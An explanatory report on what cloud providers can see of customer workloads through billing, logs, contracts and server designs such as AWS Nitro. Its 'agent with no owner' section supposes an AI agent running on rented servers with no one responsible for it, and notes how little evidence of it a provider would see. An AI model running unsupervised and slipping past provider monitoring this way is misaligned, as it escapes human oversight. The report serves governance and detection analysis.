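# What cloud providers can observe about customer workloads without inspecting them

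## What parts of a rented cloud machine belong to the provider?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A customer orders a machine through a web page or a typed command, keeps it for an hour or for years, and pays for the time. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, and Google Cloud. The customer usually gets a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical server that behaves like a complete computer.

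The provider owns the server and promises not to look at what the customer does inside it. It still keeps many records so that it can bill the customer, maintain the hardware and handle complaints when a rented machine is used in an attack. Anyone who hopes that cloud companies will notice fraud, stolen computing time or an AI system out of human control needs to know how much the provider can learn from these records without access to the customer's files and programs. Judging this first requires knowing where the customer's part of the machine begins.

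### The layers, from the ground up

At the bottom is the building, with its power, cooling and locked doors. In it stand the servers, each with processors and memory and some with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do very many simple calculations at once and are the usual hardware for AI. On the server runs the hypervisor, the software that divides it into isolated virtual machines. The hypervisor described in AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* has a short list of duties: it takes orders to start and stop virtual machines, divides memory and processors among them, and assigns them devices such as GPUs. (A customer can also rent a whole server with no hypervisor on it, which the trade calls bare metal.)

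The next layer is the virtual network, which gives each virtual machine its addresses and carries its traffic as though over separate cables. On AWS's Nitro servers, this work is done by cards physically separate from the board that runs the customer's programs, and everything the virtual machine exchanges with the outside goes through them. The customer writes the firewall rules that determine which connections may pass, and the provider's equipment applies them.

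The layers above the network belong to the customer. The lowest is the guest operating system, the machine's own copy of Linux or Windows, called a "guest" because it runs on the provider's host. Above it are the application, such as a web shop, and its data. In this report, a workload is the software a customer runs on rented machines and the work that software does.

### A line that moves

Providers call this division "shared responsibility". Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company operates everything from the hypervisor down to the physical security of the building, and the customer manages the guest operating system, the applications and the firewall rules. AWS therefore fixes security flaws in the hypervisor, for example, while the customer is responsible for fixing those in their own copy of Linux, however long that takes.

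The provider is responsible for more of the system in a managed service. AWS also runs the operating system and platform beneath S3, its file store, and DynamoDB, a database. The customer stores and retrieves data through a network address and decides who else may do so. With a serverless function, the customer uploads code and the provider runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, whenever an event such as the arrival of a new file calls for it. AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model* has a separate version for Lambda, its serverless function service, which makes the customer responsible for the code and access permissions and AWS responsible for the operating system and application platform. AWS also handles scaling and logging for Lambda. Google Cloud places serverless functions close to finished software such as its office suite, for which the provider carries most of the responsibility.

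Some things stay with the customer in every arrangement. Google Cloud lists the data and the rules about who may access it. Microsoft adds accounts and endpoints (roughly, the devices people connect from).

The charts show who has to fix what, but they are only a rough guide to who can see what. The customer is responsible for the data in a managed database, but the provider's software receives every query. The code in a serverless function belongs to the customer, but the provider stores and starts it, and so has a record of each run. With a plain virtual machine, the provider knows much less, mainly that the machine was on and how heavily it was used. The provider sees less detail as the customer takes over more layers, so a plain virtual machine is the hardest to observe. Whether the provider's staff could open the customer's layers is a separate question that depends on contract wording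 and hardware. AWS, for example, designed its Nitro servers to shut out its own operators.

### Orders and running machines

Cloud engineers also divide the system in a way that cuts across the layers. The control plane handles requests to create, start, stop, resize or delete a machine. The data plane is the running machine and whatever the customer does with it. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a virtual machine that the customer creates through the control plane and then logs in to through the data plane, for instance by remote desktop. AWS uses the terms for parts of its own infrastructure. Its data plane is the physical servers that run customers' machines, and its control plane is the services that pass on commands and collect "operational telemetry", the readings that come back from those servers.

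The systems for managing a cloud resource and for using it are separate enough that one can fail without the other. On Azure, every management request goes through Azure Resource Manager, which checks who is asking and forwards the request. If Resource Manager is unavailable, customers can still read and write their stored data. Ordinary database queries don't pass through it, so a lock that stops anyone from deleting a database doesn't stop a user from deleting all the data in it with queries.

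Control-plane orders are addressed to the provider, which must identify the account and understand the order to carry it out. In the data plane of a virtual machine, the provider carries traffic addressed to others, such as visitors' requests to a customer's website. It can therefore know exactly when an account ordered eight machines, and of what size, without knowing what they were for.

### Content and metadata

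Customer content is the code, files, memory and messages that a customer puts on the service or processes with it. AWS describes it as "content that customers transfer to us for processing, storage, or hosting". Operational metadata is what the provider records while running the service: accounts, payments, bills, measurements of resource use, and flow records, which summarize network connections (addresses, times, amounts of data) without their contents. Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility in Assured Workloads* uses the similar terms Customer Data and Service Data.

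*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed breakdown of what providers hold. The paper, which is about what governments could ask of companies that rent out computing power, draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with people in the business. It found that providers already collect customer information such as names, card details and internet addresses; billing details such as the type of hardware and the hours of use; and readings from whole clusters of linked computers, such as power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some providers also collect readings from single computers, such as how busy the AI chips are. Providers do not collect the code and data of the workload, and their systems are typically designed so that they cannot keep or inspect them. These findings rest largely on what providers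 say about themselves, in published policies and in interviews from late 2023 and early 2024.

Providers keep these records mostly for routine reasons. Heim and colleagues list billing, marketing, maintenance, preventing fraud and abuse, and meeting legal duties. A provider with no interest in governance would keep much the same records.

Metadata can contain or reveal customer content. Customers can write content into it themselves, as a hospital does if it names a virtual machine after a patient. Google Cloud warns customers with regulated data against this because its special controls may not cover fields such as resource names, labels, descriptions, user IDs, firewall rules, timestamps and machine sizes. Heim and colleagues also concede in a footnote that collecting and analysing some kinds of metadata could expose details of the customer's data. How much a given measurement reveals has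 to be determined empirically, even if it is classed as metadata.

### Whose telemetry?

Telemetry is measurement data that a running system sends to whoever monitors it. Provider telemetry is data the provider collects for its own use, from its own side of the service. Customer telemetry consists of logs and alerts produced for the customer, who chooses whether to turn them on and read them. Accounts of cloud monitoring often conflate the two, understandably, since the provider builds and brands the tools for both.

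Sonaris is an example of provider telemetry. AWS uses this internal tool to analyse potentially harmful network traffic, so that it can restrict people looking for weaknesses to exploit. On the customer's side is the CloudWatch agent, a small program that the customer has to install. According to AWS's *Metrics collected by the CloudWatch agent*, it adds to the measurements that AWS takes by default. AWS shows customers how to use it to report memory use, which is not among the instance metrics in AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances*. Memory use is missing there because the hypervisor gives the machine a block of memory, and the guest operating system tracks how much of the block is in use. Processor time, by contrast, is easy to count from outside.

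Some records don't clearly belong to either the provider or the customer. AWS measures processor use from its own side by default and shows the result to the customer. AWS says that CloudTrail, its log of requests, is active from the moment an account opens. Nobody can alter the 90-day history it keeps, but according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, that history contains only control-plane events, and a longer or fuller log exists only if the customer sets one up. The information in these logs plainly passes through AWS's systems, but AWS wrote the guides for account holders, and they show only what an account holder can look up, not whether anyone at AWS reads the entries. When somebody writes that "the cloud logs" recorded an intrusion, it helps to know whose logs they were, since nobody was warned if the alert went only to a customer who never opened it.

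### From order to first bill

When a bookseller rents one small virtual machine from EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, to run the shop's website, each step leaves a record.

1. She opens an account. If AWS follows the general pattern that Heim and colleagues describe, it now has a name, a billing address, card details and the internet address she came from. CloudTrail is already on.
2. She signs in. That is an entry too, and AWS's *Logging management events* gives its name as ConsoleLogin.
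3. She orders the machine. The order, which AWS calls RunInstances, goes into the log with the account, the time, the internet address and the software that sent it. These entries contain more than one might guess. In a sample that AWS publishes, an order from May 2016 to delete a machine, the software field shows that the sender was using AWS's command-line tool on Windows 7.
4. The machine starts up. Her order named a machine type, which determines the physical hardware, and an image, the template from which the machine boots. In the scheme of AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* it is now "pending", and costs nothing.
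5. It reaches the state "running" and the charges begin, by the second, with a minimum of one minute. They continue even if the machine sits idle and she never connects to it.
6. The website goes to work. By default AWS publishes a reading every five minutes of processor use, disk activity, and bytes and packets in and out, plus a health check every minute. Over 30 days that comes to 8,640 readings for each five-minute measure.
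7. She stops the machine while the shop is closed. The state changes, the charge for the machine ends, and the charge for its disk goes on.
8. The month ends and the bill arrives. A line in the detailed report, as AWS's *Line item details* sets it out, has a code for the product and the name of the operation, RunInstances again, and the machine's own ID if she asked for that column. The amounts can shift during the month; AWS finalises the usage charges after it issues the invoice.

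Anyone with this whole file could work out when the shop's machine is busy, roughly how much traffic it gets, and that the shop's owner pays on time. The file contains no reference to books, except perhaps in the name she gave the machine.

### An agent with no owner

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses the next step and carries it out, such as running commands, opening web pages, sending messages, and sometimes spending money. Normally a person or company is responsible for it. An unowned agent acts and pays for its own servers with no person or organisation responsible for it, however that came about. For example, somebody may have started it and then abandoned it.

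An unowned agent is itself the customer, so the logs and alerts the provider produces for the customer go to the agent. Anyone else will notice it only if the provider detects it from its own telemetry and metadata, or if an outsider complains. With a stolen account, a victim gets the bill and sooner or later complains.

Such an agent could run on a small server much like the bookseller's. A program on the server keeps the agent's notes and sends requests over the internet to a company that hosts a model. Each reply contains the next step, which the program carries out before including the result in its next request. The heavy calculation happens on the model company's machines, so the server needs little power and spends much of its time waiting. The model company receives the text of every request, while the cloud provider has an account, a small bill, and a stream of encrypted connections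 to the model company, which many ordinary businesses also produce.

Alternatively, the agent rents graphics processors (GPUs) and runs the model on them, with the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) in the rented machine's memory. Nobody outside receives the requests, so the cloud provider may be the only company able to notice anything. The provider also has more evidence: a more expensive kind of machine, bursts of heavy calculation, and, on some machine types, the GPU's power draw as a percentage of its maximum.

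Heim and colleagues aim their proposals at much larger customers, those who rent AI chips by the tens of thousands. They deliberately filter out the vast majority of workloads and exclude services that offer access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. One of their findings still applies to both kinds of agent. They rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible, with controls that providers already use widely, but in 2024 they judged it impossible to cut off a particular AI model without directly observing the customer's code or data. A provider could shut down either agent with one control-plane command if it had a reason to pick that account.

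## What do providers promise not to look at, and what may they still use?

A provider can monitor a customer only in ways its own contract allows. AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all promise not to access or use customer content, with a few exceptions, but they reserve much broader rights over the records they generate themselves. Heim and colleagues found the same broad split at smaller providers. The exact wording matters because each company categorizes data differently and allows different uses for each category.

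### How each provider sorts the data

The customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June 2026 has the shortest definitions. It defines "Your Content" as whatever customers or their users transfer to the service, plus any computational results they get from it. For the bookseller, that includes the shop's website, the list of orders and the sales report she runs at the end of the month. "Account Information" is the information she gave AWS to open and run the account.

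The readings AWS takes of her machine, such as its processor use, fit neither definition well. She did not transfer them to AWS or supply them when she signed up, and they are hardly results she computed. Read plainly, then, AWS's promise about content does not cover them, and the agreement has no third category for them.

Google Cloud does have a name for this middle ground. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice*, which took effect in April 2026, "Service Data" is the personal information that Google collects or generates while it provides and administers the service. Customer Data, meaning whatever customers provide for processing, is excluded. Service Data covers:

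- account information, such as names, contact details and job titles
- charges, payments and billing problems
- settings and configurations, including the identifiers and attributes of the customer's resources
- technical details of use, such as performance measurements, error reports, sign-in details and internet addresses
- the customer's messages to Google, including requests for support

The notice covers only personal information, so this list and the notice's limits on use don't apply to measurements that Google cannot connect to a person.

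Microsoft has the most categories. Its Data Protection Addendum is the data-handling contract for its business products, including Azure. The April 2025 edition (Microsoft, 2025) defines Customer Data as all data, including software, that a customer provides through use of the online service. Data that a customer provides to get technical support or consulting is Professional Services Data. Any data that relates to an identifiable person is also Personal Data, whichever group it is in. Microsoft's *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data* also lists service-generated data, which Microsoft generates or derives by operating a service. Microsoft's example is a log of how much a company uses Teams, its meeting and chat program. Staff use the log to find the busiest times and decide which data centres need more capacity. Microsoft also has "administrator data" (contact details of the people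 who run the account, the controls they select, and aggregated usage) and "payment data".

Microsoft has since revised the addendum. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that the May 2026 edition kept the bans on using customer data for user profiling, advertising or market research, as well as the rules on police requests.

### Is catching fraud an allowed use?

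Of the providers, Google Cloud says most clearly that it uses Service Data to detect, prevent and respond to fraud, abuse and security risks that could harm the customer, other users, the public or Google itself. The methods it describes are pattern-finding algorithms, manual review, and combining Service Data with information from other Google products. Google may therefore search customers' payments, settings and usage for accounts that resemble known abusers, without opening any files. Organisations that have signed a separate Service Data Addendum have a different list of purposes. Google's description does not show how often it runs such searches or how well they work. Google keeps most types of Service Data for no more than 180 days, which limits how far back a search can go.

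Microsoft's addendum allows it to process data to provide its products and for "business operations", which are billing and account management, commissions for staff and partners, internal planning, and financial reporting. Fraud is not on that list. For these operations Microsoft may compile statistics, but it may not read or analyse the content behind them. "Providing" a product includes preventing, detecting and repairing problems and improving security. That might cover a search for customers who attack other people, though Microsoft does not say so there. In describing the smaller data categories, Microsoft does say plainly that it uses administrator data and payment data to detect and prevent fraud. It therefore has clear permission to check a new customer's card and contact details, but to look for abuse in the logs of what a machine did, it has to rely on the broader word "security".

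AWS leaves most of the question to its *Privacy Notice*, which covers Account Information but not content. Under the notice, AWS releases account information when it believes this is appropriate to comply with the law, enforce its terms or protect itself and others. This includes exchanging information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, so an email address or card that another firm has linked to fraud could count against a new AWS account. AWS may also bill more often than monthly if it reasonably suspects that an account is fraudulent or will go unpaid.

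### When the provider may open content

AWS may access or use content "as necessary to maintain or provide the Services", or to comply with the law or a binding government order. AWS does not list security emergencies separately, so the first exception has to cover them. It would probably also cover an engineer who must look at a customer's disk because something on it is crashing a shared server. The exception would be much harder to apply to an engineer who opens the disk because the customer seems odd. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the troubleshooting clause.

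Providers may apply different rules to government requests depending on the type of data. AWS discloses content only if the law or a binding order requires it, but it discloses account information when it believes disclosure is appropriate. Google Cloud likewise shares Service Data outside the company if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for example to meet an enforceable government request or to investigate a possible breach of its terms. Microsoft applies one rule to Customer Data, Personal Data and other confidential information, and discloses them to law enforcement only where the law requires it. It first tries to send the agency to the customer. If it has to comply, it promptly notifies the customer and provides a copy of the demand, unless the law forbids it. AWS also promises to notify customers of orders for content unless the law forbids it.

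These safeguards assume that there is a person behind the account. If the customer is an unowned agent, Microsoft would be sending investigators to the agent itself, and a notice from either company would tell the agent that someone was asking about it. A gag order would prevent the notice, but investigators would first need grounds to seek one.

Customers can make an exception to these promises when they ask for support. A company that asks Microsoft for help may authorise it to take data from the product concerned, which Microsoft may use to solve the problem, investigate security incidents and improve the service. Google Cloud passes the contents of support tickets to outside firms that help it answer them, and warns regulated customers to be careful about what they share in support sessions. Providers learn little through support about customers who avoid contacting them.

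### Suspending an account without reading it

AWS does not need to know what a customer's software does in order to switch it off. It may suspend an account immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use

- poses a security risk to the service or to any third party,
- could harm AWS's systems or those of another customer,
- could make AWS or anyone else legally liable, or
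- could be fraudulent.

AWS may also suspend an account for unpaid bills, a material breach of the agreement, bankruptcy or dissolution. It can give notice by email, which counts as received when sent, even if nobody reads it. If the customer cannot fix the problem, or has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension, AWS may close the account permanently. It can also end the agreement without a reason by giving 30 days' notice.

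These powers are broad, since "could be fraudulent" is a low bar and all the evidence for it may come from metadata. But most of the grounds involve harm or nonpayment, and an agent that pays its bills and harms nobody would not obviously meet them. Two other grounds fit it better. Anyone who accepts the agreement declares that they can legally enter into contracts. A program acting for nobody cannot truthfully declare this, so AWS could plausibly call the declaration a material breach. If a company that started an agent has been dissolved, AWS can act on the dissolution alone. In both cases AWS would need to find out before it could use the clause, and the agreement requires an account to have only a valid email address and a valid form of payment.

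### Logs and locks on staff access

Each provider also has rules for when its own employees can access customer data. For its core online services, Microsoft promises that no employee has standing access. An engineer who needs access gets it for a limited time and an appropriate purpose, with management oversight. Microsoft approves this access internally. With Customer Lockbox, someone at the customer's organisation must also approve the request when a support engineer cannot solve a problem on Azure without opening customer data.

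Google Cloud's Access Transparency tool records in the customer's log when Google staff access content and why. A second tool, Access Approval, requires staff to get the customer's permission first. Google's cloud packages for European customers generally include visibility into administrative access, but only the Sovereign Controls package includes approvals.

All of these tools have gaps. Legal demands and some emergencies bypass the approval step at both companies. Lockbox does not apply when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while repairing the underlying platform. The customer has to switch the tools on, so the bookseller, who has never heard of them, would not benefit.

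They also protect little besides content. An employee who reads bills, sign-up details or processor readings does not need the customer's permission and leaves no entry in the customer's log. This weakens privacy, but it can help providers spot misuse, since a fraud team can examine the metadata of every account without alerting any customers.

### Why the companies tie their own hands

Providers have a commercial reason to promise not to look at customers' content. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that privacy has business value because customers must be able to rely on the company, and that Microsoft does not open customers' content in investigations like its 2025 review of an Israeli military customer. A bank is unlikely to move its records to a provider that reads them. Hospitals, schools and police forces often have legal duties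 about who may see their files, and Microsoft's addendum has separate terms for American health records, educational institutions and criminal justice data.

European data protection law also discourages providers from reading customer files. Under the addendum, the customer is normally the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, and Microsoft is the "processor", who acts only on the customer's documented instructions. If Microsoft read files for its own purposes, it would take on a controller's duties for that reading, as it already has for business operations such as billing.

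Providers also benefit from not knowing what customers store. AWS makes customers responsible for their content and for everything that happens under their accounts, and requires them to cover its losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of the service. Microsoft leaves customers to answer takedown requests. It assumes that all customer data includes personal data and protects it on that basis, rather than opening files to check. A provider that routinely inspected content would find it harder to argue that it had not known about illegal material on its servers, and it would have to pay people to inspect it.

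### The objection that a promise is only policy

Critics point out that a contract does not physically stop anyone. If an employee of a cloud company read the bookseller's orders out of curiosity, this would be a breach, but the bookseller would have to find out about it first, and the company would hold the evidence. Her remedy would also be small, because AWS caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months. If she pays $10 a month, the cap is $120. (For customers in the European Union, the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.) AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version on its website.

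Microsoft makes stricter commitments. The terms in force when a customer subscribes stay in force for that subscription, apart from new features, and independent auditors, whom Microsoft chooses and pays, examine its controls at least once a year. Regulators have also had some effect. PPC Land reports that the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse found seven deficiencies in Microsoft's earlier terms and accepted its office software only in November 2025, after three years of negotiation. One was that Microsoft gave too little warning about new subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data for it. Microsoft usually gives six months' notice, but in May 2026 it cut this to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI functions. Customers may still keep such a subprocessor switched off until at least six months after the notice.

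The objection seems right about what a contract can do, but it is easy to overstate. An enforceable promise with outside audits changes how a large company behaves, if only because many customers would leave after a scandal. The weakness of contracts can also help detection. Where only policy stops a provider from looking, a court order or a revised contract can let it look. Neither would give it access to a machine built so that its staff have no way in.

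### Who may read what

The table combines the three companies' terms. "Named" in the last column means the company expressly lists fraud or abuse among its uses for that kind of data.

| Type of data | Who may read it | For what | Detecting fraud and abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer content | The customer; the provider's staff and subprocessors only by exception | Running and repairing the service; legal orders | Not named by AWS or Microsoft |
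| Support material | Support staff, including outside firms | Solving the customer's problem; improving the service | Named by Google Cloud for messages to it |
| Account information | The provider; the customer's administrators; other companies in some cases | Running the account; enforcing the terms | Named by all three |
| Payments and bills | The provider; the customer's administrators | Charging; financial records | Named by all three |
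| Settings and configurations | The provider; the customer's administrators | Running the service; recommendations to the customer | Named by Google Cloud and, for the controls an administrator selects, by Microsoft |
| Usage records and resource measurements | The provider; the customer, for the readings it publishes | Performance, security, capacity planning | Named by Google Cloud for personal information; Microsoft names only security; no category in the AWS agreement |

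## How does a design like AWS Nitro keep the provider's own staff out?

A provider can more easily keep a promise about staff access if its staff have no way in, but an ordinary virtualized server gives them one. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the hypervisor has full access to the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Typical commercial hypervisors also give administrators full access to the system, according to Liguori in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. (Liguori is an AWS vice president, so he has an interest in the comparison.) An administrator who logged in to fix a fault could also copy the bookseller's customer list out of memory.

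Nitro has a no-operator-access design, which gives AWS staff no technical route to a customer's running data. *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) describes Nitro as the platform beneath every type of EC2 machine introduced since the start of 2018.

### Two computer systems in one case

The Nitro cards that carry a virtual machine's network traffic are small computers with their own chips and software, in the same case as the main board that runs the customer's programs. They also do the storage work that a hypervisor would otherwise do. The main board treats a card as an ordinary disk or network adapter, and data moves directly between the card and the virtual machine.

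The cards also encrypt network traffic and stored data. AWS says the keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, which neither its operators nor the customer's code can reach. The network encryption covers traffic between two machines whose servers both have suitable cards, so a customer's connection to the internet needs its own encryption.

The Nitro Controller, a card in the server, is the server's only gateway to AWS's control plane. The Nitro Security Chip extends the card's control to the main board and filters attempts to rewrite the board's firmware, the built-in software that runs before any operating system. This matters most for bare-metal customers, who have no hypervisor beneath them to stop such tampering.

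When the server powers on, the Controller starts first and checks its own firmware stage by stage. A tamper-resistant chip holds the keys for the next stage and unlocks them only if nothing has changed. Otherwise, the server goes out of service. Meanwhile, the Security Chip holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has checked the main board's firmware and lets them start. Finally, the Controller loads a signed copy of the hypervisor from its own encrypted drive.

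AWS left nearly everything an intruder would want out of this hypervisor. It has no network software, no general-purpose file system, no device drivers, and no shell (the prompt where an administrator types commands).

### Waiting for commands

No part of the system initiates communication with the layer above it. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller on a private channel, and the Controller waits for commands from the control plane. Each carries out the command and returns a result. AWS can therefore treat any unprompted message to a higher layer as a sign of a firmware bug or a break-in. The system is designed to block such messages and alert an operator.

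Usage readings follow the same rule. The control plane periodically calls the Controller to collect the processor figures on the bookseller's screen, rather than her server sending them out. It collects the logs of operators' commands the same way. Nitro therefore has an official, everyday route for usage figures to leave the server, but none for the contents of memory.

### One command, there and back

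Suppose the hardware under the bookseller's virtual machine is failing, and an AWS operator needs to stop the machine. "Stop" is one of the commands that the Controller passes to the hypervisor. Redford and Kuan (2023), two consultants at the British security firm NCC Group, describe the permission checks in their review of the design, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (German edition).

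1. The operator gets a token, a short-lived digital pass. It reflects the operator's identity and rights and works only for the resources it was issued for.
2. The operator sends the command with the token over an encrypted connection. The command must go through the administrative interface, a fixed set of operations, because the server has no other entrance.
3. The server checks the operator's permission again before it acts. It also checks that the command and its settings are valid.
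4. A dedicated log records the attempt, including any attempt that fails the check. Nitro's engineering team runs the log, and AWS monitors it continuously for suspicious patterns.
5. The Controller passes the order to the hypervisor, which stops the virtual machine.
6. The result returns along the same path in a predefined form.

The operator cannot read memory at any of these steps, because the interface has no operation for it and there is no shell through which to add one. Even someone who exploited a bug to run code inside the hypervisor would have trouble getting a copy out, because the hypervisor cannot open a network connection and the cards reject messages they did not request. Employees cannot install a modified hypervisor either, because they cannot put code on the servers directly and the servers accept only signed software from an authorised deployment service.

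A malicious operator could still stop machines. Quotas limit how many systems one person's misuse can affect, and Redford and Kuan compare the possible damage to that of a small hardware failure.

The design also makes debugging harder for AWS. AWS says its engineers sometimes meet subtle faults that they cannot investigate on the live server, so they have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. The same restrictions would keep AWS staff from inspecting a customer's machine when the account looks odd.

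This protection is strong against an individual employee and weaker against AWS as a company. AWS writes the hypervisor, signs it, and can replace it on running servers with almost no effect on customers. Redford and Kuan found that the development process prevents malicious insiders from adding unauthorised functions, but that finding does not cover functions the company authorises. AWS could not use the present interface to extract memory under a court order, but a government could conceivably order it to build a new one. AWS would then have to write, review and distribute the software, which would involve many more people than a secret login.

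The AWS Service Terms also include the limits on operator access, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an AWS vice president. Customers therefore have a contractual promise as well as a technical barrier.

### What NCC Group checked in 2023

AWS commissioned the NCC Group review, which Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes as an architecture review focused on specific claims that AWS makes about Nitro's administrative interface. There were seven:

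- No employee can log in to the server that hosts a customer's machine.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on that server.
- Employees cannot reach content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network disks.
- Employees cannot reach encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Every administrative command requires proof of identity and permission.
- The system logs every such command.
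- Servers run only tested, signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. They also found no secondary way in and no emergency procedure for overriding the protections, which many companies keep. AWS often quotes NCC Group's statement that it "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" the claims.

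The method limits how much that sentence can prove. Over several months, the consultants interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and read internal design documents. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built particular components. They assessed whether the design, as AWS described it, was good enough to support the claims. They say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or for whether the finished product matches the design.

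The review also excluded

- the hypervisor,
- the firmware and software on the cards,
- the cards themselves,
- the control-plane services of EC2 in general, and
- the physical site and its security.

A hidden flaw would most likely be in one of these. For example, a programming mistake in the hypervisor could let one customer read another's memory while all seven claims about the interface remained true. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that the company strictly controls physical entry at the perimeter and at the building, but this is the company's own account.

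The review is still useful evidence. Outside specialists questioned the people who built the system and found the design sound, and an insider's back door would have been an obvious thing to look for. But AWS has since somewhat overstated the result. Wilson said in slides that the review affirmed all of Nitro's security claims, but it covered only seven of them.

The storage claim covers encrypted network disks, and Redford and Kuan note that customers can choose unencrypted ones. Nitro's guarantee covers the servers that EC2 runs on, so it does not automatically extend to every managed service in which AWS's software handles the customer's data.

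### A proof for part of the hypervisor

AWS has since tried to settle some of the questions the review left open. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that separates virtual machines from one another and from the rest of the hypervisor. Mulligan (2025) announced it in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025, and AWS made it generally available in 2026, but only on machines with its Graviton5 processor.

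The engine controls the page tables, which translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into locations in the server's physical memory and so determine which memory each program can reach. In most designs, the whole hypervisor controls these tables. Here, the rest of the hypervisor must go through the engine, using a narrow set of requests. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* says that the rest of the hypervisor cannot reach customer workloads directly.

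A small program is easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that a model of the program behaves as specified for every possible input. Testing can cover only the cases that somebody tries. AWS's engineers used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a proof by machine, to establish these properties:

- **Functional correctness.** Each operation does what its written specification requires. The proof also rules out crashes and certain memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of data.
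- **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.
- **Confidentiality.** An observer who watches what the system does learns nothing about a virtual machine's private state, except what the rules permit it to release.

The confidentiality property compares two states of the server that look identical to the observer and differ only in the bookseller's private memory, which holds a different customer list in each. After the same operation runs on both, the two states must still look identical to the observer, apart from permitted releases. If this is true of every operation, it is true of any sequence of them, and the observer can never work out which list was in memory.

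This is much stronger evidence than an interview, but it covers less than the phrase "formally verified hypervisor" suggests. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who did the verification, wrote in a 2026 conference abstract that the proof covered the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and some of the handling of failed memory accesses. It did not yet cover managing PCI devices, which include the cards' disk and network connections, or the virtual interrupt controller, which notifies a machine of events it must handle. Mulligan had written "all operations" in the announcement. The proof also grew from about 260,000 lines to about 330,000 between the announcement and the abstract, so its coverage is still changing.

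Saidi says the proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into processor instructions) work correctly. He says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until they do, the evidence for the engine comes from AWS, which built it.

### Encrypting memory against the host

Under Nitro, a customer has to trust that AWS wrote the hypervisor correctly and will not later change it to give staff access. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by having the processor encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have.

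*Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* describes how the processor maker AMD developed this protection in stages. The first version, SEV, encrypted the virtual machine's memory. SEV-ES also encrypted the registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values it is working on, whenever control passed to the hypervisor. The current version, SEV-SNP, also stops the hypervisor from tampering with the memory mappings, for example to swap in an old copy of some data. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

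The customer also needs proof that the protection is real, since a dishonest host could run an ordinary machine and claim that it was confidential. In a process called attestation, the processor measures the software that the machine starts with and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and the measurement before sending passwords or data. The host cannot forge the signature in software, but the customer still has to trust the chip's maker.

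AWS uses the term "confidential computing" more broadly to include protection from its own operators, so an ordinary Nitro machine qualifies. It also offers machines with AMD's SEV-SNP. AWS says that its recent processors always encrypt memory, and that SEV-SNP machines have a key of their own. The separate key matters because general memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory modules from a server, but the processor still decrypts the data for any software allowed to read it, normally including the hypervisor. Nitro Enclaves, a separate AWS feature, isolate part of a customer's machine, mainly to protect data from the customer's own staff and programs. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* groups them with designs that still rely on the hypervisor.

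Confidential computing has limits of its own. The best known are side channels, in which information leaks through a program's effects on the hardware, such as its timing or power use, even though its memory stays unreadable. The host also still manages the machine's memory, and the article warns that the address of a failed memory access may reveal too much by itself. Protecting a large memory against tampering by someone with physical access to the hardware is expensive, and the article calls cheaper methods an active area of research. GPUs need protections of their own, so a confidential main processor does not by itself cover an AI model running on a graphics card. (The article dates from when Intel had only recently announced TDX, so its account of the available defences is an old one.)

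Encryption also doesn't protect against weaknesses inside the virtual machine. A confidential machine contains a whole operating system, and an intruder who breaks into it over the internet can read everything the customer can. The host can still switch the machine off or refuse to run it.

### Google scans memory from the hypervisor

Google Cloud sells a security service, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, that reads the memory of customers' running machines from the hypervisor. Nitro's design rules out this kind of access. The service works without pausing the machines or installing anything inside them. Google Cloud says that it scans each machine as soon as the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that.

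The scanner looks for signs of cryptocurrency mining software, such as a known program's fingerprint in memory or the mathematical constants that mining uses. Its inputs include the names of running applications, the processor time each one uses, and information about the machine code being executed. It also checks whether the core of the operating system matches the expected version, which can expose a rootkit, malware that hides from the system it has infected. At least once a day, the service copies the machine's disk and searches the copy for known malware. This provides far more detail than the readings Nitro collects.

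The service began as an opt-in. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* describes a public preview that customers of Security Command Center Premium, a paid security product, could turn on. Google now enables the scans automatically for organisations with the Premium tier, which can turn them off. The bookseller would have the scans only if she bought the product.

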